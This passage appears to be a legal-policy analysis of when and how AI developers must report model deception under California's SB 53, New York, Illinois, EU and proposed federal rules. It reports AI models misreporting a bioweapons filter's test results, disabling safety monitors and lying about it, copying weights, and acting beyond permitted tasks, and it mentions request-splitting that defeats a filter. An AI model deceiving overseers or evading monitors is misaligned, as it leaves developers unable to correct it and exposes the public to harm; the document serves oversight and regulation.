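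Other disclosures do not settle the question either. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary programme for publishing cases like those of October, but a public post is not a report to the state. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's November lawsuit, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the suit also mentions the October monitoring cases, but the suit's claims rest on other laws.

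At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, Cal OES could refuse an outsider's request for a report on the Astra case whether or not one existed.

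## Filing a report: deadlines, contents and recipients

A developer whose model's behaviour meets every part of SB 53's deception provision must report it to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The California Legislature did not define "discovering", so it is unclear when the 15 days begin.

### The California filing

Developers and members of the public file reports through the same online portal, which is linked from Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An employee or outside tester who knows about an incident could therefore file before the company does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

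The reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A complete filing about the filter that blocked 90% of dangerous requests, when the model had reported 99%, could be five sentences long. The developer would give the date of the model's false report and state that the model left failures out of a safety test it was running for the developer. The developer would also explain that the filter is the only barrier between users and expert help with a biological weapon, that it fails ten times as often as the developer had believed, and that the developer was using the model internally. The statute does not require the developer to name the model, attach logs or say whether it has fixed the filter, though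 an official would presumably ask about all three.

The report also doesn't have to include the date the developer discovered the incident. Unless Cal OES asks for that date separately, it can't tell from the filing whether the report arrived on time.

A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report. This lets it file early with incomplete facts and correct the report later. But because amending is optional, a developer that first described an incident as minor and then found it was worse has no express duty to update its report. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may not require an update either, since the first report could have been reasonable when the developer wrote it.

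If the developer discovers that the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it then has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For example, if the developer of the leaky filter finds that a user has already obtained instructions for a pathogen and has written about releasing it that weekend, it should call law enforcement without waiting to finish a form for Cal OES. Most deception that staff catch during testing will not be this urgent.

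The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, which could mean that an urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. A careful developer would still send both, because the police need to stop an attack and Cal OES needs a record of what the model did.

### What starts the 15 days

The reporting period could start when someone at the company learns of the behaviour, because people often discover an event before they know how to classify it. The provision on amended reports supports this reading, since it implies that the first report may be incomplete. The Legislature's finding that timely reporting keeps authorities "promptly informed" also supports it.

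Alternatively, the clock could start when the developer concludes that the behaviour qualifies. The clock depends on discovery of "the critical safety incident", and deception is not a critical safety incident unless it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The form also requires an explanation of why the incident qualifies, which the developer cannot give when it first sees the behaviour. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) took this view of California's law, describing it as requiring a report only when an incident had "definitively taken place". However, this reading would let the developer control its own deadline, because the clock would never start if it never finished its assessment.

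A middle reading seems best, in which the developer discovers the incident when it knows facts that would lead a reasonable developer to believe that every element is present, whether or not anyone has put that conclusion in writing. This gives the developer time to investigate properly without rewarding delay.

California courts have interpreted discovery in cases about the time limits for lawsuits. In *Norgart v. Upjohn Company* (1999), the state's Supreme Court explained that a person discovers a claim when they suspect a factual basis for it, "as opposed to a legal theory". Under that rule, the reporting period would start even earlier than under the middle reading. The rule is meant to stop people from suing too late, so a court might not extend it to a reporting duty backed by fines. Still, it makes it harder for a developer to argue that discovery means reaching a legal conclusion.

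It may also be unclear whose knowledge counts. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, so the reporting period could start when an engineer notices a gap in a log, even if the company's lawyer doesn't hear about it until nine days later. A record that no one has read is different. When OpenAI's agent suppressed safety alerts on October 3, the monitor kept recording its findings, but it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had discovered them before anyone read them.

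### A timeline from October 6

Suppose that a developer's staff find the behaviour on Tuesday, October 6, 2026, the day OpenAI's Astra denied removing a monitor. By October 12 they have retested the affected safeguard, and the results support a reasonable belief that all the elements are present. On October 20 the company formally concludes that they are.

| What starts the clock | Date | Due under a 15-day rule | Due under a 72-hour rule |
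|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the behaviour | October 6 | October 21 | October 9 |
| Facts supporting a reasonable belief | October 12 | October 27 | October 15 |
| Concluding that it qualifies | October 20 | November 4 | October 23 |

The California deadline can therefore differ by two weeks depending on what "discovering" means. If the investigation had taken three months, the earliest possible deadline would still be October 21, but the latest would be in January.

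OpenAI published its account of the Astra case on October 20. If its staff found the behaviour on the day it happened, the California deadline would have been October 21. A public post doesn't satisfy the duty to report to Cal OES, but a company that could write one within two weeks could probably also have completed the form.

The 72-hour dates are illustrative because the New York and Illinois rules do not take effect until January 1, 2027. Under either rule, the developer in this example would have to report by October 15, five days before it decided.

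### From the first finding to a decision

SB 53 doesn't prescribe an internal procedure for the days between finding the behaviour and filing a report. However, large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must follow those frameworks. The state can therefore enforce a procedure that a large developer publishes in its framework.

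Before anyone repairs anything, staff should preserve the evidence by copying the logs, prompts, written reasoning and exact version of the model to storage that the model can't reach. The usual mistake is to restore a missing monitor and restart the job, which overwrites the record of what ran without the monitor and makes it impossible to rerun the agent from the same point. A worse mistake is to ask the model under suspicion to write the incident summary.

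The person who found the problem should then tell somebody with authority to file a report, and record the time. Companies often route problems using severity scales designed for outages and break-ins, which rank an event low if it hurt nobody. OpenAI gave neither October case its top rating, P0, which may have been a sensible judgement about urgency. But if the same rating also determines whether the legal team is told, an incident could remain in an engineering queue until the deadline passes.

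Next, staff should assess each element of the provision separately. Some take an hour, and the developer will usually know at once whether the model was taking a test and what the test was meant to provoke. Assessing catastrophic risk takes longest, so that work should begin immediately, in parallel with the rest. Stopping the assessment because nobody was hurt, or because the model was being tested, is especially likely to give the wrong answer, since neither fact is enough to rule out a report.

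Developers can also wait too long for an explanation. Finding the cause inside the model may take months, and OpenAI still could not explain the October 3 case when it published its account 17 days after the event. Motive is relevant to whether the model acted "to subvert" monitoring, but a developer can often form a reasonable belief about motive from what the model did and what it said afterwards.

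The developer should record its reasons whether or not it files a report. If it decides not to report, the note should identify which element of the reporting duty was missing, the evidence for that, the baseline used to assess the risk, and any fact that would reopen the question. A note that reads only "no catastrophic risk" is nearly useless, because a later reader can't tell whether anyone considered what the missing monitor was there to protect. Staff should write the note when the decision is made, because one dated after the attorney general begins an inquiry will look like an excuse.

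In a doubtful case, filing is usually the better choice. The report is short, exempt from the public records law and open to amendment. Some companies may worry that filing concedes fault, which SB 53 does not rule out, but a developer can write that it is reporting as a precaution and does not accept that every element is present. A more serious objection is that if every developer did this, Cal OES would receive reports of trivial lies. The working group that preceded SB 53 warned that too many unimportant reports could obscure the important ones. But few companies train frontier models, and a developer can leave out trivial cases by applying the risk test honestly.

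### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have enacted California's deception provision word for word, New York in *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Behaviour that qualifies in one state should therefore qualify in all three, unless their courts or agencies interpret the words differently. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

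New York requires a developer to report within 72 hours of "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The natural reading is that the deadline runs from whichever comes first. If "or" let the developer choose the later date, it could always wait for its own determination, and the second trigger would be pointless.

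New York's legislators won this wording late in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She had proposed California's 15-day deadline, as Route Fifty reported in December 2025, but agreed to the shorter period and the reasonable-belief trigger. The change suggests that New York's negotiators thought California's wording demanded more certainty, but it is weak evidence of what California's own lawmakers meant three months earlier.

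Reports in New York go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The form requires the same four items as California's, and developers may amend their reports. Both states set a 24-hour deadline when death or serious injury is imminent, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's deadlines, which vary with severity.

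New York's law also covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. The geographical limit will exclude few commercial models, but a developer could invoke it for an internal model that has never run in New York.

Illinois has only the reasonable-belief trigger, which also has a 72-hour deadline. A developer must report both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's attorney general, who can sue over an unreported incident. In California and New York, the official who can sue does not receive every report directly. An Illinois report must contain the date, the reasons and a short statement. The state's form must also have a question about internal use, although internal use isn't on the list of what the developer's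 disclosure "shall include".

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The duty to report incidents starts when the act takes effect, but the enacted text delays the requirements for published safety frameworks and annual audits until January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting in a sentence that begins with the 2028 date, so a reader could wrongly conclude that reports aren't due until then.

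New York's amended act uses the same figures as California and Illinois, so a developer does not need a separate risk calculation for New York. The act does not contain the threshold of 100 casualties or the minimum computing cost of $100 million that Levi and colleagues also attribute to New York.

From January, a developer operating in all three states will in practice have three days to report an incident, even though California allows fifteen. It could tell New York and Illinois by October 15 and wait until October 27 to tell California, but the delay would be hard to explain if the incident was already clear enough to report to the other two states.

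### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes a reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and, unlike California, has made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

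The definition of a serious incident depends on results. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

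If a model deceives its developer about a weapons filter and staff catch it before release, the deception has not caused any of the harms that trigger reporting under EU rules, but it could still be reportable under California law.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days, which the Act does not. A company that signs the code commits to making an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company also commits to sending updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

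In general, then, the EU does not require incident reports about deception that causes no harm, but there are two qualifications. First, the code's five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, which might hurt nobody. If a model deceived its monitors to do this, the incident would be reportable under the code because of the copying, not the deception. Second, the code has signatories give the AI Office a safety report on each model and update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Deception that corrupted a safety test could undermine that case, so the AI Office might hear about it in an updated safety report.

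The scope of the duty is also disputed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues for interpreting it by its purpose and for stronger incentives to report voluntarily. It says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although California officials considered the attack below their state's threshold. Companies can notify regulators as a precaution, so this does not prove that EU law required the notice.

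Under the Act, the duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. At the time of the RubyGems incident, the duty already applied to newer models, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

### The federal government

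No federal statute yet requires developers to report this kind of deception, but the White House has asked for broader reporting. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It later put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The demand is not limited to catastrophic risk, and the visa episode would not have met California's test unless the model also deceived Anthropic.

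A Senate bill would put a duty on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The bill is before the Senate Armed Services Committee.

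S. 5601 would give suppliers 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of a model's weights. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that they would also have seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct by a model, counted from "discovering the issue is material". This second deadline is more relevant to deception. California left open whether the clock starts with the behaviour or with a conclusion that it is material. S. 5601 would start it at the conclusion, which favours the developer.

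Suppliers would also have to disclose past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. A model that lied about a weapons filter would probably count as worrying conduct, even without evidence that the lie could lead to 50 casualties. However, the duty applies only to companies that do business with the Pentagon, which left Anthropic out of its May agreements with AI companies. If that dispute continues, the bill could end up not covering one of the leading developers.

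A House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to a general duty. It would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Department of Commerce, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could send an initial report and supplement it later. Reportable events would include a model's attempts "to evade human oversight or resist shutdown", so an agent that disabled its own monitoring might be reportable even if it deceived nobody. Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to cover, and it would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and outside experts.

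### Accepting a federal standard or giving way to one

SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal document's reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting section as long as it meets that standard, and violates California law if it doesn't.

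Because guidance documents are eligible, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on any developer that opts in. October's federal practices for control incidents could qualify only if their reporting standards were at least as strict as California's. S. 5601 would be a doubtful candidate even if it passed. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but it protects military systems and supply chains, and a supplier could argue that a lie about a public chatbot's filter falls outside the bill's scope.

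Cal OES might also never see reports filed under a federal standard, because SB 53 does not require that they go to the state. New York adopted the same mechanism but requires developers that use it to send the state a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois did not add a copying rule. It accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits equivalent to its own, which is a much harder condition to meet. In return, a developer that meets the standard complies with the whole Illinois act, not only its reporting section.

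Under these arrangements the states decide whether a federal standard is good enough, whereas under pre-emption Congress would decide for them. SB 53 provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but federal law would pre-empt it to that extent even without the clause.

The draft Great American AI Act could displace state reporting duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combines federal incident reporting with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. LawAI describes the draft's reporting requirements as similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be in charge of them. It is arguable whether a duty to report deception regulates development, though a duty that applies to models still in training looks vulnerable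 to the ban.

The FRONTIER Act is more explicit. According to the blog post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, its ban on state rules covers transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary names all three state laws among those the bill would override. The bill repeats California's deception provision almost word for word, so developers would still have to report much the same behaviour, but to the federal government.

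The post points out that nothing in the bill ties the ban on state laws to the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, for instance because they compelled companies to speak, the ban could survive, and no government in the United States could require the report. Adding a sentence that ends the ban if the duties are struck down would fix this flaw.

Neither proposal is likely to become law quickly. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both parties after the November 2026 elections. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The state deadlines will therefore probably apply in January.

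### The rules compared

| Rule | Status | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Deception without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Discovering" the incident, undefined | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Covered, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
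| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Same provision as California |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Same provision as California |
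| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Under the code, awareness of the model's involvement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Generally not covered |
| S. 5601 | Proposed | Discovering an acute national security risk, or that a model's conduct is material | 72 hours or seven days | Defense Department | Probably covered as worrying conduct, for large suppliers only |
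| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Discovering dangerous activity | Seven days | Department of Commerce | Covered if the model tried to evade human oversight |

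## Trade secrets and public disclosure

SB 53 has different rules for each of the three possible audiences of a report to Cal OES about a model's deception: the agency itself, other parts of government, and the public. People describing the law sometimes confuse these rules.

### Who can read a report

Cal OES receives the whole incident report. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets only from documents it "publishes" under a different section, mainly its safety framework and transparency reports.

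Cal OES or the attorney general may then pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The developer can't veto the sharing, and the law doesn't require officials to tell the developer about it or recipients to keep the report secret. The list of recipients doesn't include other developers, other states or foreign governments.

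Members of the public can't demand copies of incident reports, because the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such a limit. In their justification, they wrote that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but they did not mention trade secrets.

The exemption doesn't guarantee confidentiality. In California, an exemption generally allows an agency to refuse a records request but doesn't forbid it to release the document. This exemption also applies to only one records law. The Legislature has its own records law, and federal agencies answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which has a separate exemption for confidential business information. Cal OES nevertheless invites developers to "confidentially submit" incident reports through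 its portal. The statute's section on reporting uses "confidentially" only for summaries of risk from internal use.

Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters reported that lawmakers and the governor would see the reports, perhaps with what companies called trade secrets redacted. Officials may share the reports but don't have to. If they do, the officials, not the companies, decide what to withhold.

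From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to publish the report, but doesn't exempt it from records requests either.

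New York opened its own reporting portal on November 10, 2026. Its incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

### What a developer can leave out

The filing to Cal OES needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The federal rules on starting a lawsuit use the same phrase. Under those rules, a plaintiff doesn't have to attach evidence, but the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that the plaintiff must give enough facts to make the claim plausible. SB 53 doesn't refer to those rules, but the same approach would suit an incident report.

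In the earlier example of the model that lied about a weapons filter, the developer could leave out the filter's design, its training data and the wording of the requests that got through. It would still have to say that the filter guards against biological weapons, because that is part of why the incident qualifies. A filing that said only "a model misreported the result of an internal test" would be true, short and plain, but it might break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which isn't limited to public statements.

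A filing with little detail is a bigger problem when the public can't see it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Cal OES can ask a developer for more, but SB 53's reporting section gives it no express power to demand an answer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is also unclear what happens after a report arrives.

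### Competitors and attackers

Developers worry that disclosure will reveal their methods to competitors. xAI raised this concern when it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company said rivals could work out "both what data xAI has and how much they lack", according to SoylentNews.

This worry is weaker for incident reports, because a useful account of a model's lie needn't describe how the developer built the model. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers give details of architecture, computing power and training only to governments. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap. A technique for making a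 model honest, for instance, is a safeguard but can be a commercial advantage too.

The security argument is much stronger. Attackers who read that a weapons filter misses one request in ten learn that it is worth trying to get past, and a list of the missed requests shows them how. But most of this danger ends when the developer repairs the filter, so the argument supports delaying publication more than permanent secrecy. Software companies already fix security flaws before publishing the details. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called for similar norms for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

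The analogy with software is limited because a software patch usually closes a specific hole, whereas a trick that defeats one company's filter may still work on another's after the first company has fixed its own. That is a reason to keep the trick from the public for longer and to tell the other companies about it. SB 53 has no mechanism for telling them.

### Candour and legal risk

Developers may also test less thoroughly if they have to disclose what they find. Kolt and colleagues list this among the obstacles to reporting, along with damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits. Hoefer observes that a candid report can record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Even the date of discovery can be embarrassing. Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic for a delay of about two months after one of its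 models sent them a false tip in July 2026. The company did not detect the tip until late September.

SB 53's confidentiality provision protects a developer from a journalist's records request, but not from the attorney general, who can forward incident reports and sue over violations. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to order the company to hand over its own records, because an exemption from the Public Records Act isn't a legal privilege.

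GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. A safe harbour would encourage candour more than secrecy does, but a company might abuse it by filing a report mainly to shield itself from liability for its own carelessness. Lawmakers could limit the protection to the act of reporting and leave the company liable for what it did before and afterwards.

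### Who can check and who can act

Nobody outside government can check an anonymous summary. If Cal OES writes that it reviewed four incidents of deception and that developers resolved all of them, a researcher cannot tell whether the repairs worked or whether the four included the worst cases of the year. OpenAI itself has argued for more openness than this, saying in September 2026 that decisions about AI development should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

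Regulators could check a company's account of its model without making the test findings public. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed that licensed outside verifiers test frontier models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could then compare these independent findings with the company's account, but the Legislature would have to approve the proposal first.

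Verifiers would not solve the problem for people who need to act. A hospital or bank that uses a model to review its own security controls would want to know that the same model had lied about a safety test. Another developer might want to look for the same behaviour. Voluntary publication can fill some of this gap, but it is inconsistent. CalMatters reported that a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents. To encourage sharing, Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute information should receive it.

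Companies also decide what counts as a trade secret in their published documents. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not assign anyone to review these decisions. According to the California Legislature, the vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see an unredacted audit report on request. SB 53's clause on keeping the unredacted text contains no similar right of access.

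California treats chemical plants more strictly. When a plant claims that its accident-prevention plan contains a trade secret, the responsible agency must review the claim and separate properly substantiated secrets from what the public may see, under rules reproduced in the Petaluma Municipal Code. Developers could reply that few officials know enough about frontier models to make such judgements, and that the attorney general could challenge an excessive redaction in court because SB 53 permits only "necessary" ones. But it is hard to tell that a redaction is excessive without seeing the redacted text.

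### What confidentiality achieved elsewhere

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party.

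NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details from the reports it receives. The FAA generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that confidentiality and leniency together make people willing to admit mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the system improves safety, because nobody can isolate how many crashes it prevented.

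NASA's aviation reporting system differs from SB 53's in two ways. NASA publishes the reports themselves in a searchable database, with the names removed, so airlines can learn from each other's near misses. There are also hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a developer's identity would be much easier to guess.

Medical devices are a less encouraging precedent. For years, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report malfunctions in summary form to a database that the public couldn't search. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the database had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database had fewer than 100 malfunction reports and the hidden one had nearly 10,000. Surgeons who checked the public records would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they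 were. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

### Trade secrets in government hands

The US Constitution limits a state's power to publish what companies tell it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and objected when a change in the law let the agency disclose much of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so disclosing them can be a "taking" for which the government must pay.

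Monsanto's takings claim depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose such data and submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim for that data. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no guarantee.

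By this reasoning, California could open future incident reports to the public more safely than past ones. A developer that filed in 2026 could object to publication by citing the records exemption and Cal OES's invitation to submit "confidentially", although neither is as firm as the guarantee in *Monsanto*. Its objection to a transfer to the governor or a federal agency would be much weaker, because SB 53 explicitly allows such transfers.

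But Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for a licence, whereas a frontier developer must report an incident and gets no licence in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies hand over their ingredient lists, which the state could publish. A developer would probably cite that case against any law that required reports to be published in full.

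A company claiming trade secret protection would still have to identify a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The design of a filter could qualify. The fact that a model lied about the filter probably doesn't, because avoiding embarrassment isn't a competitive advantage. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the training-data law in March 2026, partly because xAI's claims were too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. The judge left open the possibility that xAI could prove its case with better evidence.

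### Compelled speech

Under the First Amendment, the government needs a good reason to make people or companies speak. Courts are more lenient when the government requires factual disclosures in commerce. Bernal found that the training-data law was probably lawful on this basis, because it gives people information for choosing between AI models (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI appealed, and in July California urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold the decision (Weld, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, 2026).

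On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. By two votes to one, it let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy, which are facts about their own operations. But it found that California probably could not make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or their own financial risks from climate change. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the risk reports required predictive and subjective judgements. The dissenting judge would have blocked all the emissions reporting, and further review could change the outcome.

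The date, the description and the answer about internal use in an SB 53 report are facts, but the reasons the incident qualifies include a judgement that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which is a prediction and arguably a subjective one. California could reply that the judgement concerns a specific event the developer has already investigated, and that preventing mass casualties is a stronger reason for compelling speech than informing investors.

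A reporting duty can raise First Amendment issues even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to confidential reports on risks to children that online businesses had to prepare for the state. Secrecy may even weaken California's position, because the state can't easily defend a report as information for buyers if no buyer will see it. If a court struck down the requirement to give reasons, SB 53's severability clause would preserve the rest of the reporting duty.

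### One incident, three audiences

Suppose that the developer of the leaky filter has now repaired it, and that most of the requests that got through had been split across several messages. Kolt and colleagues' distinction between information about risks and information about how a model works suggests roughly the following division:

| Detail | Cal OES | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
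| The model left failures out of a safety test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The filter guards against biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the repair |
| Reported and actual blocking rates | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the repair |
| How staff discovered the lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting requests defeated the filter | Yes | Yes, over a secure channel | Not while it might work on other models |
| Exact requests that got through | Only if needed to check the repair | Only vetted safety teams | No |
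| The filter's design and training data | Only if needed to check the repair | No | No |
| Name of the developer and model | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, if customers use the model |

Cal OES needs the most detail because it has to judge whether the danger is over and whether other safeguards depend on the same model's reports. For other developers, the most useful facts are that a model gave deceptive reports while testing a safeguard and that comparing those reports with the logs revealed the deception. They can make the same comparison without knowing whose model it was.

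A three-sentence public version could state that a model testing a filter against biological misuse reported that the filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests, when the real figure was 90%. It could add that staff found the discrepancy in the logs, that they have repaired the filter, and that the developer no longer lets the model test safeguards without an independent check. An attacker would learn little from this, because the weakness no longer exists.

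The model's name is the most debatable item to disclose. Publicity gives companies a reason not to look for such lies, but customers who rely on the model for similar checks can't protect themselves without the name. If the model was never released outside the company, customers have much less need for the name, and it could stay confidential.

Cal OES's annual report might have to omit even the three sentences. If this were the year's only incident of deception, a strictly "aggregated" account would be a count of one, perhaps with a note that it involved internal use. The developer could publish the fuller version itself, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

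## How unreported incidents are found and punished

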